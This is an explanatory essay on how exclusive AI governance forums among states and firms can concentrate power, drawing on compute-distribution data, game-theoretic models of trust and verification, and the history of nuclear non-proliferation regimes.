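# Power concentration in exclusive AI governance arrangements among states and firms

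## What a closed governance forum is and how it can concentrate power

A closed forum is a body or agreement that makes rules affecting many states or firms but gives a vote or a seat to only a few of them. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), it could be a pact among three chip-making countries on who may buy advanced chips, or an agreement among five companies on when a model is too dangerous to release. An outsider is a state or firm that is affected by the rules but has no vote on them. A small forum isn't closed if its rules affect only its members, because then there are no outsiders.

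People usually want a closed forum for AI because they fear what could happen if many actors had frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Arguments for such forums often draw on three ideas from arms control. Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading beyond those who already have it. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, whether the parties keep an agreement. Benefit sharing means giving those who forgo a technology part of what it yields, such as access, money or equity. The best-known attempt to combine the three is nuclear control, which split the world into states that may hold nuclear weapons and states that may not.

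The worry about closed forums is entrenchment, meaning a lasting advantage that members gain through the arrangement itself and that outsiders cannot easily undo. The main difficulty is telling whether the arrangement itself produced the advantage.

### The power that a forum adds

The members of a closed forum are usually powerful, but this is weak evidence that the forum entrenches them. A state may have had money, an army and large technology companies long before the forum existed. AI may then make it stronger, whether or not it signs any agreement, because it has the chips and engineers to use the technology well. The forum can add to these advantages, for instance if its members agree to sell chips only to one another. Only this added power is evidence that closed forums entrench their members. Analysts who don't separate these sources of power could mistake any summit the United States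 attends for a cause of American dominance.

In principle, testing whether a forum concentrates power means comparing the world with the forum to the same world without it. Suppose a country hosts 75% of the world's AI computing power when it joins and 80% five years later. If it would have reached 79% without the forum, the forum accounts for only one of the five percentage points. Researchers can't observe the 79%, so they have to estimate it from the trend before the forum began, from similar states that stayed out, or by tracing how the forum could have caused the change.

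### Who holds AI capacity now

The starting distribution is already very unequal. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, estimates in its preliminary report that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. China has 15% and all other countries together have 10%. (Computing power for training and running AI models usually goes by the name "compute".)

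These figures come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and "top 500" is a slightly misleading label for them. They searched company announcements, existing lists and other public sources for systems running between 2019 and early 2025, and kept those with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. That gave about 500 systems, which they estimate make up 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They think the country shares are broadly representative, but warn that the shares could change dramatically as the totals grow. They also counted machines by location, not by user, so chips in Virginia rented by a company in Nairobi count toward the US share.

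Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. So the countries that host AI compute, the companies that own it and the frontier developers are three overlapping groups. A forum of governments or of AI labs could therefore leave out a company that owns a large part of the hardware.

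Further up the supply chain, a single company often dominates. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI identifies three steps where one company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in Europe for the machines that print the finest chip patterns, TSMC in East Asia for making the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips. At other steps, including cloud services and high-bandwidth memory, the three largest firms together have more than 60%. Most countries have very little of this supply chain. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites an Oxford analysis that found only 32 countries host the data centres needed for advanced AI development.

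The United States leads China by much less in AI models than in chips, even if the best Chinese models are some months behind. In the panel's figures for 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, so China had a third of the models on perhaps 15% of the compute. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index in April, described American and Chinese models as constantly trading places at the top of the rankings. This matters for any plan to control AI through chips, because a large lead in compute need not produce an equally large lead in what the models can do.

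A lot of this concentration grew without any forum. Pilz and colleagues find that the share of AI supercomputer performance held by companies, rather than governments or universities, rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The five big owners in Epoch AI's data gained their eight points in under two years by acquiring chips faster than everyone else. If a closed forum had opened in early 2024, people could easily have attributed that gain to the forum by mistake.

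### Five ways a forum can add power

Agenda setting happens first, because someone has to decide which options go to a vote. Suppose a rule on testing AI models has three drafts, with invented values. Draft A is worth 10 to the members and 2 to outsiders, draft B is worth 7 to each, and draft C is worth 3 to the members and 9 to outsiders. Having no rule is worth 1 to everybody. If the members circulate only draft A, outsiders who can only accept or reject it will accept, since 2 is more than 1. Without threatening anyone, the members gain 3 points over draft B by not circulating it.

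Many countries would be in that position today. The panel cites a UN trade and development estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Some may be absent because they lack staff and AI infrastructure, not because anyone shut them out. The panel says that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow the technology. Whatever the reason for its absence, a country that takes no part sees the draft only once it is finished.

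Members of a closed forum can deny outsiders an input if they control something that outsiders need and cannot easily replace, and agree to withhold it from anyone who doesn't accept their terms. The outsider then has to comply, do without, or spend years building a substitute. How much the forum adds depends on the number of suppliers. Where one company has nearly the whole market, the government that has authority over it can already cut off buyers without the forum. Where three companies share a market, a buyer that one of them refuses can go to another, so denial only works if their governments act together. A closed forum should therefore matter more for memory or cloud services than for ASML's machines. Models are harder to withhold than any of these, because once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, nobody can recall it.

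Rules can also favour large firms without mentioning size, by imposing the same costs on every firm. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a safety rule requires tests and audits costing $20 million a year. A firm with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.2% of it, while a firm with $50 million pays 40% and probably leaves the market. A large firm could rationally support a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its smaller rivals more. In frontier AI, however, the price of hardware already keeps small firms out. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, at $7 billion, with costs doubling every year. The $20 million compliance cost is about 0.3% of that. Compliance costs would instead hurt smaller firms that adapt models or build products on them. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of compute would mostly spare those firms.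 In a closed forum, members decide whether to include such a threshold and where to set it, and outsiders learn of the decision afterwards.

Members also get information that others lack and earlier access to models. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. The panel reports that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. A closed forum can narrow this gap for member governments but not for others. Members would share incident reports, test results and trial access to unreleased models only with each other. This advantage could compound since, as the panel notes, access to frontier models is increasingly important for producing the next generation of models. A firm that gets a model six months early can spend that time using it to build a better one.

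Early rules can also become locked in. At first a rule affects few people, so few object. Then firms build products and audit teams around it, regulators train their staff on it, and later agreements copy its definitions. By the time outsiders have the expertise to argue for something else, any change costs everyone money and needs the votes of members who like the rule as it is. However, how hard rules are to change varies a lot. *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber 2005) discusses Europe's monetary union and its predecessor, and describes flexibility as perhaps the most striking feature of the new international arrangements, most of which leave considerable room for changing the initial terms. An early rule with a review date and an amendment procedure that outsiders can use is much weaker evidence of entrenchment than a rule without them.

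### Why joining does not prove benefit

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber argued against inferring that states expect to gain from an arrangement because they join it voluntarily. That inference is a natural defence of closed forums, since outsiders keep asking to join them. According to Cafruny's (2001) review of the book, Gruber held that both dominant schools of international relations wrongly assume that cooperation benefits every party to it.

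Gruber's alternative rests on what he terms "go-it-alone power". Some states can set up an arrangement that pays off for them even if the others stay away, and once it exists, staying away is worse than it used to be. The argument is clearest with numbers, which here are purely illustrative:

| Situation | Members get | Outsider gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No forum | 10 | 10 |
| Forum exists, outsider stays out | 13 | 4 |
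| Forum exists, outsider joins | 15 | 6 |

Before the forum exists, the outsider has 10 points. Creating the forum cuts its outside option, which is what it can expect if it stays out, to 4. Joining gives it 6, so it rightly joins, but it is 4 points worse off than before the forum existed. An observer who arrives after the forum is created sees only a free choice of 6 over 4 and counts it as a gain of 2.

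The members in this example do not need to threaten anyone. They get 13 without the outsider, so they can go ahead in good conscience and leave membership open. In Gruber's terms, they have removed the status quo from the set of feasible alternatives. His best-known case is the North American Free Trade Agreement. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (Gruber 1999) argues that nobody bullied or coerced the Mexican and Canadian governments, yet they joined an arrangement they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" because they did not want to be left behind.

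The same table shows a limit on benefit sharing. To bring the outsider back to 10, the members would have to hand over 4 of their 15, leaving them with 11. That is more than they had at first but less than the 13 they can get by going ahead alone, so self-interest gives them no reason to hand over more than 2. The outsider then ends up with 8 at best. Members with go-it-alone power may well make a sincere offer to share benefits and still leave outsiders worse off than when they started.

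This is harder to apply to AI because an outsider's position before the forum may differ from what it would have been without the forum. Suppose foreign AI systems were about to undercut the outsider's industries, so that its position would have dropped from 10 to 4 anyway. Then the technology caused the loss, and the forum made the outsider better off by offering 6. The outsider behaves the same way whether the forum or the technology caused the loss. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what would have happened without the forum, which is hard to determine for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

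*Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Rosecrance, 2001), a review of Gruber's theory, praised its insight into why states join institutions that they might have been expected to resist, but disagreed with its explanation of why such institutions have grown in number and strength. The insight about joining is enough for judging closed forums. Joining proves that a state prefers membership to exclusion once the forum exists, but not that the forum's existence benefits or harms that state.

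### What small groups do well

A closed forum can still be useful, because small groups agree faster. Five parties form 10 pairs that could disagree, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. Speed matters when models improve within months and governments have to choose between acting on thin evidence and acting too late, which the panel calls an "evidence dilemma".

A closed forum also has fewer parties to monitor. If two countries host about 90% of the relevant compute, an agreement between them would cover most of what inspectors need to see, while inspectors under a worldwide treaty would mostly visit places with no large AI data centre.

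The argument from danger is probably the most serious one. The panel judges that developers of open-weight models have almost no ability to stop misuse after release, because others can retrain the model for malicious purposes. Being too open is therefore a permanent mistake, while a group that was too strict can relax its rules later, although the worry about lock-in is that it may not want to. But developers' lack of control after release also protects outsiders, and non-proliferation removes that protection along with the danger. A country that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps its data at home, and no foreign company can revoke its access.

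One should also compare closed forums with the open ones that actually exist. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to long-standing defects in global governance and expects any new order to come from middle powers, regional institutions, networks of officials, companies and non-governmental organisations, so many new rules will probably start in groups with limited membership. Wide membership doesn't spread power by itself. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's programme for spreading AI depends on private investment and expertise, and so risks deepening poorer countries' dependence on the large technology companies of the global North. If that is right, an open forum can entrench firms that have no vote in it.

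A small group can negotiate rules more easily than a large one, but it may have more trouble getting outsiders to comply. Outsiders who had no part in making the rules, and who doubt that members will keep their own promises, have less reason to follow them.

### Four questions for any closed forum

Whether a particular forum entrenched its members is a matter of record, and four questions bring out most of what matters.

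- Who had a seat? This includes who could vote, who could only speak, and who wrote the drafts.
- Who gained, and by how much? The relevant gain is the one over what members would have had without the forum, in money, market share or capability.
- Did outsiders and members comply? Members can break rules too, and an outsider that signs may do so only on paper.
- Did the circle later open? New members count for something, but more so if they got votes and could change rules that the founders had written.

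## How mistrust changes a state's decision to comply

A state can want an agreement to succeed and still break it, because it expects the other side to break it first. Game theorists study this problem with an assurance game, in which both sides do best if they cooperate, but a side that cooperates alone does badly. Suppose two states have promised not to train AI models above a certain size, with these purely illustrative payoffs:

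| | State B complies | State B cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A complies | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| State A cheats | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Neither state wants to cheat on a partner that complies, since it would get 3 instead of 4. Let p be the probability A assigns to B complying. A's expected payoff is 4p if it complies and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if it cheats. So A complies only if 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. A state that is 60% sure its partner will comply will therefore cheat, even though both would be better off if both complied.

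A also has to guess how much B trusts A. Even if A is certain that B wants the agreement to work, A should expect B to cheat if A suspects that B thinks A is only 50% likely to comply.

Verification makes compliance less risky. Suppose that inspectors detect cheating with probability d, early enough for the deceived state to restart its own programme and get 2 instead of 0. Complying is now worth 4p + 2d(1 − p), while cheating is still worth 2 + p, so A complies if p is at least (2 − 2d)/(3 − 2d). This threshold is 1/2 when d is 0.5 and about 0.29 when d is 0.8. With good inspections, a state can therefore rationally comply even if it thinks the other side will probably cheat.

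This calculation assumes that a state keeps its 3 points from cheating even when inspectors catch it. If getting caught reduced those points to 2, the threshold at d = 0.8 would fall further, to about 0.18.

Trust only helps if states prefer honest cooperation to cheating alone. Suppose a state values complying with an honest partner at 4 and cheating on that partner at 5. It would then cheat even on a partner it trusted completely, and only detection could stop it. If getting caught cut the 5 to 2, and inspectors caught cheating with probability d, cheating would be worth 5 − 3d on average. Inspectors would have to catch at least a third of all cheating for complying to be worth as much.

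The model assumes that states meet only once, so they can't punish each other later or build a track record, and that inspectors never raise false alarms. It also assumes that inspections have no downside, which is probably the most misleading assumption, because inspectors see more than they came to check.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A state could prove that it isn't secretly cheating on an arms deal by opening its territory to inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this openness can also expose military weaknesses. In their model, inspectors must see enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learned to attack or to arm. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe. If openness carried no military risk, the two states could always make a deal,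 however tempting it was to cheat, so fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why states so rarely limit their weapons.

The assurance game can include this loss. Suppose that inspections with d = 0.8 lower a complying state's payoff by half a point because they expose its secrets, while a cheating state avoids the loss by steering inspectors away from anything sensitive. The threshold for trust then rises from 0.29 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 that applied without inspections.

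Iraq in the 1990s is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. At the time, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. A refusal to open a site is therefore weak evidence of cheating when the site holds other secrets.

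Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on air forces would have needed them, because factories for civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were.

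The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Most later agreements between the superpowers covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was an exception. American negotiators first asked for inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections at home. They settled on much narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

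These cases show convincingly that officials worried about exposure, but they are weaker evidence that exposure alone prevented a deal. Iraq, for instance, planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so Washington had other reasons to refuse one.

More uncertainty about a rival can even make cooperation more likely. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes agreements more likely because other states become less sure what to expect from it. A government that was sure its rival would cheat now sees some chance that it won't, and may risk a deal with strict monitoring. The assurance game gives the same result. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the state still won't comply without inspections, but it will comply with them if d is at least 0.5.

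Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party carry out inspections and reveal only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to believe that this inspector is impartial and free of spies. A closed forum that sends its own members' inspectors into an outsider's data centres would struggle to meet either condition.

### Building trust with costly steps

A state can also earn trust by doing something that a state with bad intentions would avoid because it would lose too much. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that such costly signals can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This condition is likely to hold because both kinds of state lose when a partner exploits them, but only an untrustworthy state gives up a gain by not exploiting its partner.

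In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain the mechanism with a two-round version of Kydd's model. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its partner, and a hostile state gets the reverse. Either gets −1 when its partner exploits it and 0 when neither cooperates. The first-round payoffs are the same but scaled by how much is at stake in that round. If very little is at stake, a hostile state cooperates to look benign and then cheats in the second round. If too much is at stake, a benign state won't risk cooperating. In between, only benign states cooperate, so cooperating shows that a state is benign.

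The range of suitable first steps can be narrow. With these payoffs, if each state gives the other a 25% chance of being benign, the first round must be worth between 50% and 100% of the second. If the chance is only 10%, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. Kydd's result that benign states can always find a suitable first step holds in both cases, but very mistrustful governments would have to choose one within a narrow range without knowing each other's payoffs.

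When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, intermediate stakes worked best, as the model predicts. But players cooperated much less than predicted, and low initial trust made cooperation substantially harder, although in theory benign players should have been able to overcome it. These results suggest that costly signals reduce mistrust without removing it, but they are only modest evidence about states because laboratory players aren't governments.

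Late in the Cold War, Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded many sceptics that he had no expansionist aims by taking steps to disengage from Europe that an expansionist leader would have avoided. Signing a declaration of AI principles would not distinguish an expansionist state from one without such aims, because either could easily sign. Letting a rival's inspectors into a large data centre, or abandoning an expensive training run, would be more convincing.

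### When an outsider gives up a technology

In the assurance game both states make the same promise, but under benefit sharing only the outsider promises to give up the technology. Let b be the value of the benefit the members offer and r the outsider's estimate of the chance that they will deliver it. Complying is then worth r·b to the outsider.

If the outsider builds the technology itself, it has a chance q of winning a prize worth V and pays a cost c. With probability d the members detect the programme and impose a penalty s. The outsider therefore complies if

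r·b ≥ qV − c − ds

The right-hand side is its outside option. Take the illustrative values V = 100, q = 0.3, c = 10, d = 0.5 and s = 20. The outside option is worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10, so if the members promise a benefit of 15, the outsider needs r to be at least 2/3. The result is sensitive to the other values:

| Change to the example | Outside option | Trust needed (r) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 10 | 0.67 |
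| Benefit rises from 15 to 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Detection rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 20 | No level is enough |

Members can get an outsider to comply by offering it more or by making the outsider's own programme less likely to succeed. If they deny it chips and its chance of success, q, falls to 0.2, the outsider complies even if they offer nothing, and ends up 10 points worse off than before. This is a version of Gruber's go-it-alone power.

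The inequality leaves out any safety the outsider gains when dangerous technology spreads less. It also treats r as fixed, although members may lose interest in paying once the outsider has dismantled its programme.

In their preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a promise that members would still want to keep. They model a leader and a laggard racing towards a transformative AI system without knowing how far away it is. Smaller discoveries along the way bring benefits, but research sometimes causes accidents that harm both sides. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

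The deal can hold without an outside enforcer, depending on how much the discoveries are worth and how far behind the laggard is. When the smaller discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing, sometimes without being offered anything. When they are worth more and the final prize is large, the deal may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one worked example, it holds only at a gap of two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. If the smaller discoveries are valuable enough, both sides race whatever the gap.

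Paying a laggard to stop racing can be less reliable than sharing technology with it. A laggard that stops racing in return for payments falls further behind, until the leader no longer has to fear it and stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will reject the deal. One large advance payment doesn't solve the problem, since the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. However, Stafford and Trager also found cases in which only cash works.

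Benefit sharing can persuade a weaker state to leave a race, but it doesn't prevent entrenchment. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader always reaches transformative AI first and doesn't share that last discovery. From then on, the leader gains and the weaker state bears a cost in every period.

Members could share any of the benefits that Clare, Manning and Dennis describe in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*: resources, access to AI or profits. Access through a company's servers is easy to withdraw, so a mistrustful outsider should give it a low r. Chips already in the country are harder to take back, but they also improve the outsider's chances of building its own frontier model. Members are therefore often least willing to share the benefits that outsiders can trust most.

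### What inspectors could check in AI

Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications. Two later papers examine how states could verify compliance with such a treaty. The researchers would like verification to work, so the obstacles they report are more credible.

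Chips are the easiest part to check, because so few companies make them. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most of the computing capacity also sits in relatively few large data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is hard to hide. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory much more easily than they could find chips already sold, especially smuggled ones. If states didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose all the income from them.

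Military data centres revive the conflict between transparency and security. If a state refuses to show them to anyone, it can't prove that it has no large stock of undeclared chips. Secrecy matters even more for cyber weapons. As Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) put it in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". Cyber weapons lose most of their value once an opponent knows about them, whereas artillery shells can be counted without that loss.

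Algorithms are much harder to check than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of these innovations took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But researchers need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale, and those are easier to notice.

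Better algorithms also make chip controls less effective. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast rate. A treaty that limited chips but not research could become unverifiable within a few years.

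Copies of a model are probably the hardest thing to check for. The trained parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state that has trained a dangerous model and deleted every copy may have no way to prove it. A surviving copy could run on a few chips, even if the model took 100,000 to train. Barnett therefore wants limits to apply before anyone trains such a model.

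Because research is hard to check, Scher proposes monitoring people as well as machines. Plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Interviews will help less as AI systems do more of the research. Scher lists 28 mechanisms, not all of them ready for use, and ranks whistleblowers first for finding covert projects. A possible model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

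AI could also let inspectors check software without learning its secrets, as the INF sensor did for missiles. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report to human inspectors only whether it contains prohibited research. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody had manipulated it.

States could also watch each other without any agreement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which states hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They think this stays stable only while states can see into rival projects and are able to damage them. Security at these projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign intelligence services.

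### Whether fewer parties make cheating easier to trace

Each state in an agreement knows whether it has cheated. If evidence of cheating appears, a state that has complied has one suspect in a two-member agreement and four in a five-member agreement. This favours small forums only if nobody outside the forum could have done the same thing, because the number of suspects depends on how many actors are capable of the prohibited activity, whether or not they are members.

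Few actors can carry out very large training runs. The United States and China, which already deeply mistrust each other over chips, host most of the compute that such runs need. But attribution is less of a problem for these runs, because a giant data centre has an address. A small forum would help more with evidence that can't be tied to a place, such as an anonymous model that is suspiciously good. Yet outsiders are also most likely to be suspects in such cases, since they may have copied the model or developed the algorithm on a handful of chips.

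Emery‑Xu and colleagues consider an international monopoly in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. They expect it to need less invasive monitoring than a system that supervises AI development in every country, though it might reduce national sovereignty. It would also concentrate power more than any other option, so outsiders would have to trust the organisation's promises even more. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute, so states might well refuse both options.

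Having fewer parties to an agreement doesn't make a member's motives clearer. If one of two members keeps inspectors out of a military data centre, the other knows who refused but can't tell whether the centre contains a forbidden training run or ordinary military secrets.

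## Nuclear control: the Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' group

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had about nine and offered to give them up. A committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had written a report on how to do this. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Countries would keep only safer activities, such as small research reactors.

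The committee chose ownership because it didn't trust inspection alone. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to prove that a legal plant was secretly serving a weapons programme. Under the Authority, any such plant in national hands would be illegal, so inspectors would only have to find it. The committee also wanted the Authority to spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have plants to seize too.

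Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman picked to present the plan to the United Nations, added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The committee had already expected the handover to happen in stages, but Baruch wanted the whole system, including the punishments, to be working before the United States gave up its bombs.

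This order was risky for the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors early on. If the plan then collapsed, the United States would still have had its bombs and would also have known much more about Soviet industry, the kind of exposure Coe and Vaynman describe. Losing the veto would also have been dangerous, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN in 1946.

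Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls later, with the veto intact. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan that December by 10 votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them.

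Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Barton Bernstein argued in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives more weight to Stalin's determination to have his own bomb, whatever the Americans offered. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and these works disagree in a similar way. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

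The timing supports Holloway's view. Stalin ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so Baruch's changes can't have caused it. Soviet spies inside the American project had also made the programme likely to succeed, which gave Stalin a good alternative to an agreement. Baruch's terms probably made the plan easier to refuse, but a fairer plan would have helped only if Stalin had been willing to stop the programme.

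### The treaty's bargain

By 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could now destroy each other, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think this shared vulnerability made agreement possible where the Baruch Plan had failed. In 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of a treaty to a disarmament committee of 18 nations in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons then won some additions, including a promise of disarmament. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970.

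It divides its members into two classes:

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I and II | May not hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them | May not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Have no duty to accept inspections | Must accept inspections covering all their nuclear material |
| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and should help others to obtain it | Have the same right |
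| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Have the same duty |
| VIII | Can each veto any amendment | Can veto an amendment only while on the board of the nuclear inspectorate |
| IX | Tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 | Did not |
| X | Can leave with three months' notice | Can leave with three months' notice |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors can often tell whether a state without nuclear weapons is keeping its promise not to acquire them, because they can weigh its uranium. The nuclear-weapon states promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline and no inspectorate, so they can keep their weapons for decades and still argue that they are complying.

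NPT members without nuclear weapons have votes, so the treaty as a whole isn't a closed forum. It has 191 parties, and its review conferences, held about every five years, work by consensus. But only five states count as nuclear-weapon states. No other state can qualify because the cut-off date is 1967, and changing that date would need the consent of all five. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let it expire if disarmament stalls.

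The inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The agency has 178 member states but only 35 seats on its board. Thirteen go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's general conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The agency can't impose penalties, but if the board thinks a state is breaking its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or military action. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto these measures, whether they target itself or another country.

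The five recognized nuclear states all had weapons before anyone signed the treaty, which gave them legal recognition and fewer nuclear rivals. How much they gained depends on how many other states would have built bombs without it, which researchers also dispute when assessing whether the treaty works. More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons, and nine have them now. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that the nine had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and that the United States and Russia held 90% of them.

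States without nuclear weapons may well have gained from the treaty too. Each gave up the chance of a bomb but became less likely to have a nuclear-armed neighbour. Japan, for example, can do without nuclear weapons more easily if South Korea has none. An unequal treaty can therefore leave the states with fewer rights better off than no treaty would, as long as they value each other's restraint more than equality with the great powers. Many non-nuclear states also had American or Soviet protection, which made a bomb of their own less valuable.

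### The suppliers' group and India's exemption

India never joined the treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Gheorghe, a scholar of international relations at Bilkent University, argues that competition among suppliers played a key role in India's programme. A supplier that refuses a risky sale loses the revenue, and the buyer can go to a competitor, so no supplier has much reason to be strict on its own. By the 1970s other countries seemed likely to follow India.

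Seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common export rules. They worked outside the NPT partly because France, a major exporter, did not join the treaty until 1992. Forming a separate group was also faster than amending the treaty, which would have needed approval from a majority of its members, many of them buyers who wanted easier access to nuclear technology.

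The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is much closer to a closed forum than the NPT is. Its members decide by consensus what they will export and on what conditions. Buyers outside the group have no vote, although Article IV of the NPT promises them access to peaceful technology. The group has no treaty of its own and can't punish anyone, so each government applies the group's guidelines through its own export laws. In 1992 the members agreed that, apart from the five nuclear-weapon states, they would sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities. This gave buyers a commercial reason to join the NPT.

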